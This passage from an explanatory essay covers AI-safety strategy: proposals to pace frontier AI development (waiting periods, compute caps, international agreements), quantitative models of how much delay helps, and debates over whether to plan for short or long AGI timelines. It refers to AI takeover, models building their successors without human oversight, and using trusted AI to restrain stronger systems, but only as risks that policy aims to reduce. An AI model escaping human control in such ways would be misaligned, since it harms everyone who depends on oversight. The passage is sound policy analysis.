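*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlines a US law that uses several of these methods. Companies would assess the risks whenever they began training a new frontier model or using it internally. Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test the model, and evaluators would work inside the companies. If a model posed an unacceptable risk, the government could block its training, internal use or sale, but only through a defined procedure.

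Amodei also wants a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, in which AI models improve the next generation of models. He points out that companies have used AI for routine parts of this work for years, but he thinks no company should let a model build its successor without any human involvement or understanding. To draw a line between these extremes, he suggests a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days, only for models with significantly greater capabilities than earlier ones. A qualified agency could lengthen it substantially.

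Anthropic has taken some steps of its own, including the six-week training delay. Amodei said no security incident had prompted the delay and that Anthropic would extend it if necessary (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). As an experiment, Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research, and it has paused some model launches. More than 100 of its staff are moving to safety work (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*).

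A company can do all this while trying to stay in the lead. Amodei believes a leading company can pull its rivals towards better safety practices, which he calls a "race to the top", but he accepts that its lead also speeds up the whole field. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thinks the speedup isn't worth it if even the best company's precautions are far from adequate. Mowshowitz notes in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026) that a company can also set a good example from second place, and Amodei admits this. If so, Anthropic could buy some time by not trying to lead.

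### How much time these measures would buy

The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group where Lifland works, has estimated how several of these measures would affect two milestones. The first is AI that matches the top human AI researchers and fully automates AI research. The second is AI that can automate nearly all white-collar work, which makes it at least AGI. For Anthropic's training delay, Lifland refers more loosely to the arrival of "dangerous capabilities".

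| Measure | Milestone | Median delay |
|---|---|---|
| Six-week delay to one training run | Dangerous capabilities | 2 to 3 days |
| 14-day wait, kept up throughout takeoff | Full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks |
| 14-day wait, kept up throughout takeoff | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | About 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90-day wait | Full automation of AI research | About 2 months |
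| 60 to 90-day wait | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | About 3.5 to 5 months |

These are medians of very wide distributions. The figures for the longer wait also assume that the rule begins in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model, assumptions Lifland calls generous. Lifland thinks the estimate of 2 to 3 days is slightly too low.

A six-week delay to a training run sets Anthropic back by only a few days because its research continues in the meantime. Staff and existing models can keep testing ideas, and the run can use whatever they find. The main loss is that the new model starts helping with research six weeks later. If the new model would make research 5% faster than the old one does (an invented number), Anthropic would lose 5% of 42 days, or about two days of progress.

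A waiting period has a larger effect because it applies to every new model. The delays accumulate, since each model arrives later and then has to wait too. They also matter more as takeoff proceeds. When models improve slowly, last month's model is almost as useful as the newest one, but once AI does most of the research, a month-old model could be far behind. These two effects probably explain why a 14-day wait delays the second milestone by about four weeks.

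Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a 15% cap on capabilities research from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion, meaning very rapid progress driven by AI research, by about a year. That is much longer than any delay in the table, but a cap's effect on the speed of research wears off if companies keep buying chips. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, the economist Li Gan (2026) assumes that a frontier company's computing power doubles every six months. At that rate, a company that cut capabilities research from 64% to 15% of its computing power would be using as much for that research as before the cut after about 13 months, though it would still be behind where it would have been without the cap. In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, elifland and romeo (2026) would ideally combine a cap with a waiting period, because the cap slows research immediately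 and the waiting period has better long-term effects.

In the earlier invented example, a six-year safety research programme had a 60% chance of finishing before AGI. A delay of three days raises that chance by less than a tenth of a percentage point. Five months raises it to about 63%, and a year to about 68%. Larsen and Dean say that even the year gained from their cap would most likely be too little to prevent an AI takeover, and they want people to use it to set up something that lasts longer.

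### Plans for many years of delay

Lifland wants many years of slowdown because he doesn't think people are a year or two from knowing with high confidence how to align superintelligence, even if AI speeds up the research as the companies hope. The longest delay in the table, five months, is far too short by that standard.

He would start by pausing AI research and development as soon as possible, to gain time and to show China that the United States is serious. The US would then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. One model is the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040: Plan A*, which proposes an ambitious international effort to pace frontier AI development, alongside other policies. In that plan, countries coordinate before any of them regulates much at home. By August, Lifland and colleagues thought it might be better to start with domestic rules and then extend them to other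 countries.

A second model, which the AI Futures Project calls Plan S, comes from the technical governance team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group that has long warned about superintelligence. Scher and colleagues described it in the 2025 paper *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. A coalition led by the US and China would ban training runs above 10^24 operations, a level that the leading models of 2023 had already passed. It would monitor somewhat smaller runs and prohibit research that brings superintelligence closer or makes the agreement harder to verify. People could keep using existing AI. Because the parties wouldn't trust each other, they would track AI chips and check how they were being used. The halt would last until development could continue safely.

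Scher and colleagues think the agreement would have been technically sufficient if countries had adopted it at the time. They warn that better methods could weaken it, because a limit on computing power is less useful once a smaller training run can produce an equally dangerous model. They acknowledge that the political will for such a deal doesn't exist yet.

If negotiations fail and China's leaders seem determined to race regardless, Lifland would fall back on Plan B. The US would resume development, but only as fast as it needed to stay ahead, and would look for ways to slow China down. The time this buys depends mainly on the American lead. The AI Futures Project puts that lead at four to eight months, according to Gan, and thinks a rival would need about a year to catch up if the leader stopped completely. Plan B might therefore buy about a year, or more if the US managed to slow China.

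*On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* is a little more hopeful about international agreements than current politics would suggest. Frontier AI depends on huge numbers of chips from a very specific supply chain, which gives governments something to control. The essay also argues that political will could change dramatically once AI starts to transform the world. Its author is still fairly pessimistic about domestic regulation, and more pessimistic about international restraint.

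### The objection about China

Amodei still considers a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". He argues that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that its benefits are great, and that companies can build it safely. He says Anthropic would stop building it if the company ever stopped believing it could be built safely.

But Amodei doesn't think competition with China rules out a slower pace. According to Mowshowitz's summary of the second essay, he argues that the US has other ways to hold China back and enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions. His three-step plan from September combined continued limits on chip exports and coordination with China on safety, which could include an incident hotline.

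Some researchers think the US could delay for longer than its short lead suggests. Parrack (2026) argues in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* that the main US advantage is having about nine times as much AI computing power as China. As AI does more of the research, more chips mean more AI researchers and more experiments, so the US could use its larger supply to make up lost ground. The argument weakens if export controls fail, or if China pools its chips and the US can't. Lifland and colleagues add that slower American progress would also slow China, because Chinese companies would have less capable American models to learn from and less valuable secrets to steal.

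If Chinese hackers could steal the weights of the best American model, a pause would give China time to catch up. Any plan to buy time therefore also needs the security work in Hobbhahn's plan.

These replies suggest that the US could delay for several months, and perhaps a year. They don't show that it could wait many years while China continued, so Lifland is probably right that such a long delay needs China's agreement. People who disagree about how soon AGI will arrive can accept this. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Daniel Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil disagreed about how likely an intelligence explosion is before 2029, but both thought the US should stop antagonising China if it will need a global treaty on superintelligence.

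Another objection in the discussion was that people still wouldn't understand what was at stake if development paused now. A pause that begins before most people see the need for it may be hard to sustain. But a government that waits until the danger is obvious may have no time left to negotiate, so it makes sense to build the means of slowing down before there is agreement on using them, which is roughly what the employees asked for in their letter.

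### The objection about regulatory capture

In early December Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, had called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", which means that companies shape regulation to suit themselves, for example by supporting rules that they can afford and smaller rivals can't. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) also describes a chilly reception for Amodei's ideas outside Anthropic. The suspicion is reasonable, since Anthropic had gone public less than two weeks before the essay appeared and would be subject to any resulting law.

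Parts of the plan don't fit this explanation well. The waiting period would restrict the companies with the strongest new models and give the others time to catch up. Amodei also wants states to be free to pass stricter laws in most areas, and he doesn't want companies to be protected from lawsuits just because they comply with a federal law. A company looking for lenient rules would more likely ask for the opposite. Testing and auditing costs could still fall hardest on small developers, depending on which companies the law covered.

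### When delay costs more than it saves

The philosopher Nick Bostrom makes a different case against long delays. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), he considers only the interests of people alive now. For them, he argues, superintelligence is like risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill them, since it might cure most diseases and ageing. Many people die during each year of delay, before they can benefit.

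Bostrom begins by supposing that people have about 40 years left on average without superintelligence. If superintelligence goes well and everyone's yearly risk of dying falls to that of a healthy young adult, they might have about 1,400 years left. Three per cent of 1,400 is roughly 40, so building superintelligence raises average life expectancy unless the chance that it kills everyone is above about 97%.

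This shows only that such people should prefer a very risky superintelligence to none at all. They would do better still to wait if waiting made it safer. Bostrom's fuller models therefore include progress in safety, and the basic trade-off is easy to see in a simplified version. Let *H* measure the danger of building superintelligence now, so that the chance of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−*H*). Safety research reduces *H* at a rate *y* per month, and people die of other causes at a rate *m* per month. After a delay of *t* months, the chance that someone alive today survives both is

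e^(−*mt*) × e^(−*H*e^(−*yt*))

Waiting is worthwhile as long as *y* times the remaining danger is greater than *m*. About 60 million of the world's 8.2 billion people die each year, so *m* is roughly 0.06% per month. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 20% today, which makes *H* about 0.22:

| Danger removed by a month of safety research | Best delay | Chance of catastrophe after it |
|---|---|---|
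| 8.3% | 3 years and 4 months | 0.7% |
| 0.9% | 11 years | 7% |
| 0.2% | None | 20% |

Gan derives the first speed from the AI Futures Project's judgments, and the other two are invented. If safety research is ten times slower, the best delay is longer, because reaching the same level of safety takes more time. If the research achieves almost nothing, waiting is no longer worthwhile. So someone who cares only about people alive today can support years of delay if safety research works reasonably well. Anyone who also cares about future generations has reason to wait longer.

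Bostrom's own results often favour a shorter, later delay. Under many of the assumptions he tries, the best course is to develop AGI quickly and then pause briefly before using it fully. During the pause, researchers could study the actual system, which is the main attraction of the endgame safety that Byrnes describes. But this works only if a company can stop at the right moment, even with rivals close behind and a very valuable system ready to use. Bostrom also warns that a badly designed pause could do more harm than good.

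### Would the extra time go to safety?

Time helps only if people use it to make AI safer, and nobody has measured how much danger a month of safety research removes. Gan's model shows how much depends on this. It calculates the danger of losing control of AI in each month as

(danger from the current model + danger per step forward × speed of progress) × e^(−*S*)

where *S* is the stock of safety knowledge. If development slows down, the world spends more months with each dangerous model. The danger from the steps forward doesn't change in total, because the same steps are spread over more months. A slowdown therefore usually has to increase *S* in order to reduce the overall risk.

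The numbers in Gan's main scenario come from the AI Futures Project and are judgments, not measurements. At full speed, takeoff lasts 18 months and has a 75% chance of ending in catastrophe. Strict safety requirements cut that to about 40%. Gan treats those requirements as a year's pause at the start. For the pause to reduce the risk that much, each month of research must remove 8.3% of all later danger. Gan also cites surveys in which the median AI researcher put the danger much lower, at 5 to 10%, though those surveys cover more than a rapid takeoff.

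If safety research achieves nothing, some ways of slowing AI progress make catastrophe more likely. In Gan's scenario, a rule that fixes capabilities research at a low share of computing power delays the end of takeoff by a year and raises the chance of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points. Making researchers use 21-month-old models raises that chance by 16.8 points, because most of the extra time comes late in takeoff, when the models are most dangerous.

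How a company uses its spare chips also matters a great deal. In Gan's model, safety knowledge grows at about twice its usual speed during a pause if the company gives all the computing power from capabilities research to safety, and at half its usual speed if it gives it all to customers. A month of the first kind of pause is therefore worth more than four months of the second. In Larsen and Dean's example of a cap, capabilities research gives up 45 percentage points of the total computing power, most of which go to customers. Only 7 points go to other research, including safety, which rises from 4% to 11% of the total. If all of that other research were safety research, Gan's formula would make it only about 30% faster, because extra computing power has diminishing returns.

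A company could also give safety research more computing power without slowing capabilities, by taking it from customers. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) examines this option. In its main scenario, customers lose about a ninth of the services they would have had during takeoff, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 51% with no delay in capabilities. This can't replace extra time entirely, because some research has steps that must be done in sequence, however many chips are available, and more chips don't help governments negotiate.

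The way a slowdown ends also affects the risk. If companies keep buying chips during a pause, they may be able to make several years' progress quickly afterwards. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* argues that this happens only if the restriction ends suddenly or companies evade it, and if progress can then largely catch up. In Gan's scenario, faster progress after an early year-long pause lowers the risk by 4.7 points even if researchers learn nothing, because the world spends less time with each dangerous model. But that result depends on faster steps being no more dangerous than slow ones. If people need time to notice problems between one model and the next, as Shah and colleagues' approach assumes, a sudden rush would be worse than steady progress. An agreement to pause should therefore also set out how development will resume.

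Anthropic's recent steps are some evidence that a company will use extra time for safety. It has named the work it wants to do in the six weeks and is moving staff to help with it. But its capabilities research continues, and it can change its plans at any time. Governments could leave companies less choice. According to Gan, the AI Futures Project has suggested requiring a company to spend at least 25% of its computing power on published safety research and 70% on customers, which leaves at most 5% for making its models more capable.

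## The case against putting the shortest timelines first

If pacing buys only months, or perhaps a year, that seems to be a reason to concentrate on the possibility that AGI arrives very soon. Many people in the field think this possibility deserves more effort than its probability alone would justify, and Hobbhahn's plan and Jurkovic's advice both lean that way. Mia Taylor and the philosopher Will MacAskill question this view in a note from Forethought. They set aside how likely each timeline is and consider where effort would do the most good.

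### Why early arrival seems to deserve extra effort

The main argument is that an extra researcher adds more to a problem that will have received less work by its deadline, as in Cotton-Barratt's formula.

Suppose 100 researchers think AGI is equally likely to arrive in 10 years or in 20. If they split their time equally between the two scenarios, each scenario gets 500 researcher-years in the first decade. If AGI hasn't arrived by then, the 20-year scenario gets another 1,000 in the second. If all 100 instead spend the first decade on the 10-year scenario, the 20-year scenario still gets that 1,000. So even with equal odds, it can make sense for everyone to work on the 10-year scenario first, provided the other work can wait. But work that needs 20 years of serial time can't wait, because starting it a decade late would leave only 10 years, however many people worked on it.

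Cotton-Barratt also suspected that people avoid preparing for early AGI because they fear looking silly. If someone correctly gave it a 1% chance and spent 20 years preparing for it, the work would look like a waste afterwards in 99 cases out of 100. He wrote this in 2015, when almost everyone thought late arrival was much more likely. This fear probably deters people less now that so many of their colleagues expect AGI soon.

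In a comment on Ord's *Broad Timelines*, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt gives further reasons for most people to focus on short timelines. He argues that useful work is easier to design for a world that still resembles the present one, and that people think more realistically about events that feel close. He expects work aimed at early AGI to remain fairly useful if AGI comes late, but thinks work aimed at late AGI would be less useful if AGI came early. He also thinks short timelines are riskier, and that most kinds of safety work achieve more where the risk is higher.

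This last reason depends on how high the risk is. On the logistic curve that Karnofsky rejects, a little extra work helps most when the chance of avoiding disaster is 50%. If that chance is 50% with early AGI and 90% with late AGI, extra work helps nearly three times as much with early AGI. If the chances are instead 1% and 20%, it helps about 16 times as much with late AGI.

Delaney describes the same split in *What timelines to act on*. People who think catastrophe is unlikely should expect much of the danger to come from unusually early AGI, and should prepare for that. Those who think catastrophe is very likely may do better to prepare for late AGI, where success is still reasonably likely. Delaney finds the arguments for short timelines slightly stronger overall, and suggests planning for the date by which AGI has a 30% chance of having arrived. That date is earlier than the median but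 well after the earliest imaginable one.

### Two formulas for leverage

In Forethought's model, safety work gets its leverage from making an AI takeover less likely, or from making the future better if no takeover happens. Forethought's *Are Short AI Timelines Really Higher-Leverage?*, another edition of the same note, gives the formulas:

takeover impact = (P₁ − P₀) × K₀

trajectory impact = P₁ × (K₁ − K₀)

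P is the chance of avoiding a takeover, and K is the value of the future if people avoid one. K runs from 0, for a future as bad as a takeover, to 1, for the best achievable future. The subscript 0 marks the outcome without the work, and the subscript 1 marks the outcome with it. The total impact is the sum of the two.

Suppose a project raises the chance of avoiding a takeover from 60% to 61%. If K, the value of what people would be saving, is 0.27, the project is worth 0.01 × 0.27 = 0.0027, but it is worth only 0.0016 if K is 0.16. The usual argument for putting short timelines first is based only on how much people can reduce the risk and leaves out K.

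Suppose a different project leaves P, the chance of avoiding a takeover, at 60% but raises K from 0.27 to 0.28. It is worth 0.6 × 0.01 = 0.006, more than twice as much as the first project. Nobody knows whether raising K by 0.01 is as easy as raising P by one percentage point.

### Who should prepare for which date

Taylor and MacAskill compare scenarios in which AI research is fully automated by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. In the 2027 scenario, one of today's leading US companies almost certainly reaches full automation first, takeoff is fast, and no binding international agreement exists. By 2035, the world has had years to get used to AI at least as good as today's, and China has a substantial chance of leading. By 2045, the US and China are about equally likely to lead.

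They expect takeoff to be slower if it comes later. AI can improve AI through better software, better chip designs or more chip factories. Software is the fastest of these routes and probably the first that AI will automate. Also, if each improvement is hard to make, AGI will arrive later and progress after it will be slower.

They think preventing an AI takeover would preserve the most valuable future if AGI comes in 2035. If it comes in 2027, a small group could use it to seize power before institutions had time to react. If it comes in 2045, authoritarian governments will probably have more influence, and there will be more time for a man-made pandemic or a war between great powers to happen before superintelligence helps to prevent it.

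Taylor and MacAskill estimate that the future is worth 30 to 50% more in the 2035 scenario than in the 2027 one. Someone who could cut the risk of takeover by one percentage point in the 2035 scenario should therefore focus on the 2027 scenario only if they could cut the risk there by more than about 1.3 to 1.5 points. They think experienced researchers and policymakers who can start immediately could plausibly do this, because a field with so little time would be short of talent, not money.

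Funders are in the opposite position, because it is hard to spend tens of billions of dollars well in a year or two, before new organisations can grow and new researchers can train. A longer timeline would give them more to fund. It might also include a long period in which donors could pay for AI systems that do research as well as humans and are still under control, in numbers limited only by cost. Taylor and MacAskill therefore advise funders to focus on timelines closer to 2035.

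They also point out that resources grow. The effective altruism movement, which includes many of the donors and researchers in AI safety, has grown by roughly 10 to 25% a year. Eight more years at that pace would leave it with two to six times its current resources. But growth favours waiting only if a donor's money grows faster than everyone else's spending on the problem. If the chance of success rises with the logarithm of total effort, a fund that triples while the total also triples has no more effect than before, and it has less if governments begin to spend heavily. The difficulty of spending money quickly is therefore the better argument for waiting.

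Work on the longer-term future, such as preventing AI-enabled coups and helping societies reason well about what they want, is useful only if people avoid an AI takeover. Taylor and MacAskill think people are more likely to avoid one if AGI comes late, because the safety field would be larger, society would know more, and a slower takeoff would let people use weaker, trusted AI to restrain stronger systems.

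The best counterargument they know is that today's models may be unusually safe. Developers train them on human writing, which probably makes it easier to teach them human values, and a later design might lack this advantage. They are also unsure whether extra years would make it easier to improve the future. People would understand the problems better, but the safety field would probably lose some influence, especially if a government or a Chinese company led the development of AI. They tentatively recommend aiming this work at about 2045.

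### The calculation for 2027, 2035 and 2045

Taylor and MacAskill each estimated K by multiplying four probabilities. They assumed that nearly all the expected value lies in futures close to the best possible, and that any one of four failures in the next century would rule out such futures. Each probability is conditional on people having avoided an AI takeover and all the failures in the rows above.

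| Chance that | Taylor 2027 | Taylor 2035 | Taylor 2045 | MacAskill 2027 | MacAskill 2035 | MacAskill 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power does not become extremely concentrated | 76% | 80% | 75% | 80.1% | 86.5% | 80.1% |
| No other catastrophe ruins the future | 97% | 96% | 95% | 98.5% | 97% | 95.5% |
| Enough people have good enough values | 57% | 65% | 55% | 16.0% | 19.5% | 13.7% |
| People reflect well and can cooperate | 50% | 55% | 40% | 34.5% | 41.6% | 40.1% |
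| K as published | 0.21 | 0.27 | 0.14 | 0.044 | 0.068 | 0.043 |
| K recalculated from the rows above | 0.210 | 0.275 | 0.157 | 0.044 | 0.068 | 0.042 |

Extreme concentration means that fewer than 20 people control nearly all the world's resources. "Good enough" values are ones that, after careful reflection, would lead people to a near-best future. The fourth row covers dangers such as societies fixing their values too early, or groups with different values failing to reach bargains that suit them all.

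Taylor's published result for 2045 contains an arithmetic error. Her factors multiply to about 0.157, not 0.14, so the future is worth about 1.75 times as much in 2035 as in 2045, not 1.93. MacAskill's ratio rises slightly, from 1.58 to 1.62. The 2035 scenario still comes first for both.

For her first row, Taylor considers the chance that one country gets far enough ahead to dominate the others. For 2027, she gives the US an 85% chance of doing so, with a 22% chance of a coup if it does, and China a 10% chance, with a 50% chance of extreme concentration if it does. The total is 0.85 × 0.22 + 0.10 × 0.50, or about 24%. The total for 2045 is similar, but China accounts for 25 percentage points of it and the US for only about 2.

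But nearly all of the 2035 scenario's advantage over the 2027 one comes from the last two rows, the estimates of people's values and of how well societies will reflect. Without those rows, the advantage would be only 4% on Taylor's figures and 6% on MacAskill's. They are also the hardest rows to estimate. Taylor calls her numbers in both "illegible guesses", and MacAskill felt particularly unsure about the fourth. The two also disagree about why 2045 is worse, which Taylor attributes mostly to poorer reflection and MacAskill mostly to worse values.

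Neither author puts much weight on the result. Before doing the calculation, they expected the future to be worth more if AGI came later, because early arrival seemed so chaotic. They changed their minds partly because they had underestimated how much more likely China is to dominate on longer timelines. They also say that a slightly different model, or estimates made on another day, could easily have put 2027 first. Their main lesson is that people should consider the value of the future as well as the risk of losing it.

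That lesson also depends on what someone values. A person who mainly wants people alive today to survive can ignore most of the table, since K measures closeness to the best possible future and survival could be nearly as valuable to them in any of the three scenarios. They should focus on the timeline where they can reduce the risk most. If, as MacAskill's figures imply, avoiding a takeover secures only 4 to 7% of what the future could be worth, work to improve the future looks very valuable in comparison. Greenblatt says this is the objection to his view that he is most sympathetic to, but he doesn't currently accept it.

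### Adding the chance of each timeline

Leverage is only part of the decision, because a high-leverage timeline may be very unlikely. Suppose a research team can start at once and could reduce the risk of takeover by two units if AI research is fully automated by 2027, one unit if that takes until 2035, and half a unit if it takes until 2045. These figures are invented.

| Date | Chance | Units of risk removed | K | Leverage | Leverage × chance |
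|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 15% | 2 | 0.21 | 0.42 | 0.063 |
| 2035 | 50% | 1 | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.135 |
| 2045 | 35% | 0.5 | 0.16 | 0.08 | 0.028 |

The team has the most leverage in 2027, but it should aim at 2035 because that date is so much more likely. If the chances were 35% for 2027 and 30% for 2035, aiming at 2027 would be worth 0.147 and aiming at 2035 would be worth 0.081, so the team should aim at 2027. For a funder who could remove only one unit in 2027 but two in 2035, aiming at 2035 would be worth more than eight times as much as aiming at 2027 under the original probabilities.

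The table assumes that each project helps only on the timeline it was meant for. If Greenblatt is right, the team's work for 2027 would still have some value later. If that work were half as useful in 2035 as work designed for that date, it would gain about another 0.068, for a total of 0.13, and the two projects would be almost tied. Slow work aimed at 2035 adds no value in 2027 if it isn't finished by then.

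### How fast to spend money

Donors face a related choice between spending now and investing to spend more later. In *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, Cook and Corlouer (2022) built a tool to calculate the best spending schedule. They tentatively concluded that funders together should spend at least 5% of their capital a year on AI risk, and in some cases up to 35%, compared with the 3% at most that they estimated funders were spending at the time. In most cases the best schedule did only 5 to 15% better than spending just the interest, so a moderately wrong rate isn't necessarily disastrous.

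A simpler, earlier model shows how the best spending rate depends on the timeline. In the model, funders decide once a decade how much of their money to spend on safety research, and they invest the rest. They know neither when AGI will arrive nor how much research it will take to make it safe, and if they have done too little, everyone dies. If the median AGI date is ten years away, they should spend about 5% a year in the first decade. If it is about 30 years away, the best spending rate peaks at around 3%. If it is a century away, they should spend nothing for 50 years and about 1% a year after that. The model assumes that money turns into research instantly, so it leaves out the serial time that would make an early start more valuable.

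The trade-off is easiest to see with only two possible dates. Suppose a fund of $100 million is the only money available, and it would double between the early date and the late one. Let *p* be the chance of the early date and *x* the number of millions spent before it. If the chance of success rises with the logarithm of total spending, the fund should choose *x* to maximise

*p* × ln(*x*) + (1 − *p*) × ln(*x* + 2 × (100 − *x*))

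The answer is *x* = 200*p*, up to the whole fund. A 10% chance of early AGI justifies spending $20 million before the early date, a 20% chance $40 million, and a 50% chance the whole fund. If the money would quadruple instead of doubling, a 20% chance would justify only about $27 million. Neglect is therefore a good reason to spend a larger share of the fund on early AGI than its probability, but a small chance of early AGI doesn't justify spending everything.

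### Do timelines change what anyone should do?

johnswentworth (2022), in *AGI Timelines Are Mostly Not Strategically Relevant To Alignment*, argued that people spend too much time on the question. At any moment, it would take at most about 18 months to put the best available alignment idea into practice, test it and deploy it. If AGI is further away than that, researchers should be looking for better ideas, whether they have 10 years or 100. Recruiters need to look about five years ahead, since a brilliant beginner may need three to five years of study before contributing anything important. Beyond that, they should invest heavily in training in any case.

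One commenter objected that if AGI comes within ten years, the first dangerous systems are much more likely to resemble current models. Methods for understanding today's models might fail completely on another design, so the date affects which methods are worth developing. johnswentworth agreed that the design matters a great deal but thought researchers should study which design is likely, instead of inferring it from the date.

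Another objection was that some research, such as work on what it means for a system to be an agent, pays off only after many years, while better ways of confining an AI might gain just a few weeks. A researcher with 3 years left would surely choose differently from one with 30. johnswentworth replied that the best foundational work solves problems that block many different approaches, so it produces useful results along the way. If this is true, researchers lose less if AGI arrives before they finish. But the claim covers only the best work, and researchers can't always tell in advance which work that will be.

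Even by johnswentworth's own rule, timelines matter more now than they did in 2022, when most forecasters were very confident that takeoff wouldn't begin within 18 months. Christiano's recent warning that AI could take over within 6 to 12 months shows that some serious researchers no longer share that confidence. Anyone who agrees with Christiano should be putting the best available methods into practice now. For people who expect AGI in 10 to 30 years, the argument is still quite persuasive as advice about technical research, but less so for donors and policymakers, whose opportunities can change a great deal over 20 years.

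### Institutions and resilience

Other critics of the focus on AGI's arrival date think society's response matters more. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) consider AI transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly. But they argue that people and organisations change slowly, and that this will limit the pace of AI's effects more than its capabilities will. They give the example of medicine, where AI may speed up drug discovery but clinical trials would still take years, so the useful question is how to make testing faster and more efficient.

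*AI as Normal Technology*, written by two of the same people and published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, set out an earlier version of this view. It uses "normal" to include technologies as transformative as electricity and the internet. If this view is right, the year in which a company first builds AGI is a poor guide to when most of its effects will arrive. Society would have longer to prepare, but preparing would involve changing institutions, which is also slow.

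Kapoor and colleagues therefore want many kinds of defence, of which alignment is only one. They consider resilience, society's ability to withstand and recover from harm, the most neglected. Because they expect highly capable models to remain widely available, they don't think society can rely on aligning those models or keeping them away from dangerous people. They accept that slowing change can provide valuable time. But they criticise people who treat slower progress as the main way to stay safe, because those people share the AI companies' belief that capabilities will overcome every other obstacle.

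Noema's *What Humanity Needs To Flourish In The Next Decade* makes a similar complaint that there is plenty of concrete discussion about building and aligning more capable AI, but little about preparing society to absorb it. *AI resilience is the latest buzzword, but what does it actually mean?* (Woollaston, 2026) reports that the OpenAI Foundation has committed $25 billion to "societal resilience in the age of AI", so money may no longer be the problem. Taylor and MacAskill worry about this situation, in which donors have tens of billions of dollars but there may not be enough good projects ready to use them.

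Some resilience work would help on almost any timeline. A hospital that can keep running after a cyberattack is safer whether the attacker is a criminal in 2027 or an AI in 2040. But if organisations change as slowly as Kapoor and colleagues believe, they will also be slow to adopt defences, while a few attackers can adopt new AI tools immediately. Resilience built for human attacks may also do little against a superintelligence with the wrong aims.

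The more basic disagreement is about AI companies themselves. A company that automates its own research doesn't have to wait for hospitals or courts to change, so takeoff could begin before most of society has adopted even today's AI. Kapoor and colleagues take this possibility seriously and plan regular tests for it. They doubt many forecasts of it because agents have improved much faster on tasks that are easy to check than on open-ended ones, as in the trial where reviewers rejected the papers. If agents begin to pass such tests, the case for relying on slow institutional change will be much weaker.

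### What a wrong bet would cost

If everyone prepares for early AGI and it comes late, much of the loss would be work that nobody started, such as new research fields, organisations and training programmes. Their growth compounds, so a field that grows by 20% a year and starts five years late will be only about 40% as large at any later date as it could have been. Ord recalls that about ten years ago Allan Dafoe was trying to found a field called AI governance, and that Ord himself didn't know what Dafoe was talking about. The field now has hundreds of practitioners, whom governments are eager to consult. Someone sure that AGI would arrive by 2020 would have had no reason to help Dafoe found it.

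Putting the shortest timelines first could also damage the field's credibility. The scenario *AI 2027* was meant to illustrate what could happen, but many news outlets reported it as a precise prediction. If 2027 passes without the events it describes, Ord expects some people to dismiss those who wrote it, and perhaps everyone who worries about AI. Cotton-Barratt had raised the same danger in 2015 but thought people could guard against it. Ord suggests avoiding statements that would discredit the field if AGI comes late. He would also be less willing to compromise his values to please the companies and officials in charge today, because they may not be in charge when AGI arrives.

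Policies designed for early AGI can also backfire if AGI arrives later. Limits on chip exports may hold China back for a few years, but by 2035 they would have given it 13 years and a strong incentive to build its own chip industry. According to Ord, the White House considered this when it drafted the limits but was focused on shorter timelines.

If everyone prepared for late AGI and it came early, donors would still have most of their money invested, students would be halfway through their training, and promising theories would be unfinished. Companies might lack the security and monitoring that Hobbhahn considers indispensable, and governments would have to improvise. If this led to an AI takeover, there would be no later chance to correct the mistake.

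The second mistake is probably worse, because people who prepared too early would usually still have time to change course. This is the best reason to lean towards early dates, but it doesn't justify neglecting late ones altogether, since people who started again in 2035 would have lost nine years of work on slow projects.

People disagree about whether the field focuses too much or too little on early AGI. Ord thinks governments, universities and the public do far too little to prepare for it, but that people already working on AI risk may have gone beyond hedging and begun to bet on it. He guesses that if someone's best option would take five to ten years to produce results, it remains the best about half the time once they allow for the chance that AGI comes first. One commenter replied that the field isn't hedging well, because plenty of people study problems other than alignment on the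 assumption that there is time. The commenter had seen almost no reports on how to solve those problems if AGI came early.

Both could be right, because different groups in the field may be making opposite mistakes. Cotton-Barratt suggested running separate efforts for early and late AGI instead of looking for one strategy that suits both. Individuals would then choose between these efforts partly based on what they can do. Delaney thinks people already working at AI companies or in key government posts should concentrate on very short timelines and high-school students should prepare for longer ones, even if they all agree on when AGI is likely to arrive.

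## How much time is left

How much safety planning should focus on early AGI depends on how likely early AGI is, and published forecasts are decades apart. In November 2026, the AI Futures Project predicted that AI would probably take over all AI research in 2027. In a survey of experts that spring, the median date was 2050, but for a broader milestone. Such differences in what is being forecast explain only some of the disagreement. Planners also need to know how fast progress will be once AI does the research.

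### The length of tasks AI can complete

METR times skilled people on software tasks and then gives AI models the same tasks. For each model it fits a curve:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*b*)

Here *t* is the time a task takes a person, *h* is the model's time horizon, and *b* is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the model succeeds half the time. If *b* were 1 (an invented value), it would succeed 80% of the time on tasks a quarter as long. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the horizon measures how hard a task is, not how long the AI works on it. The AI is usually several times faster than a person.

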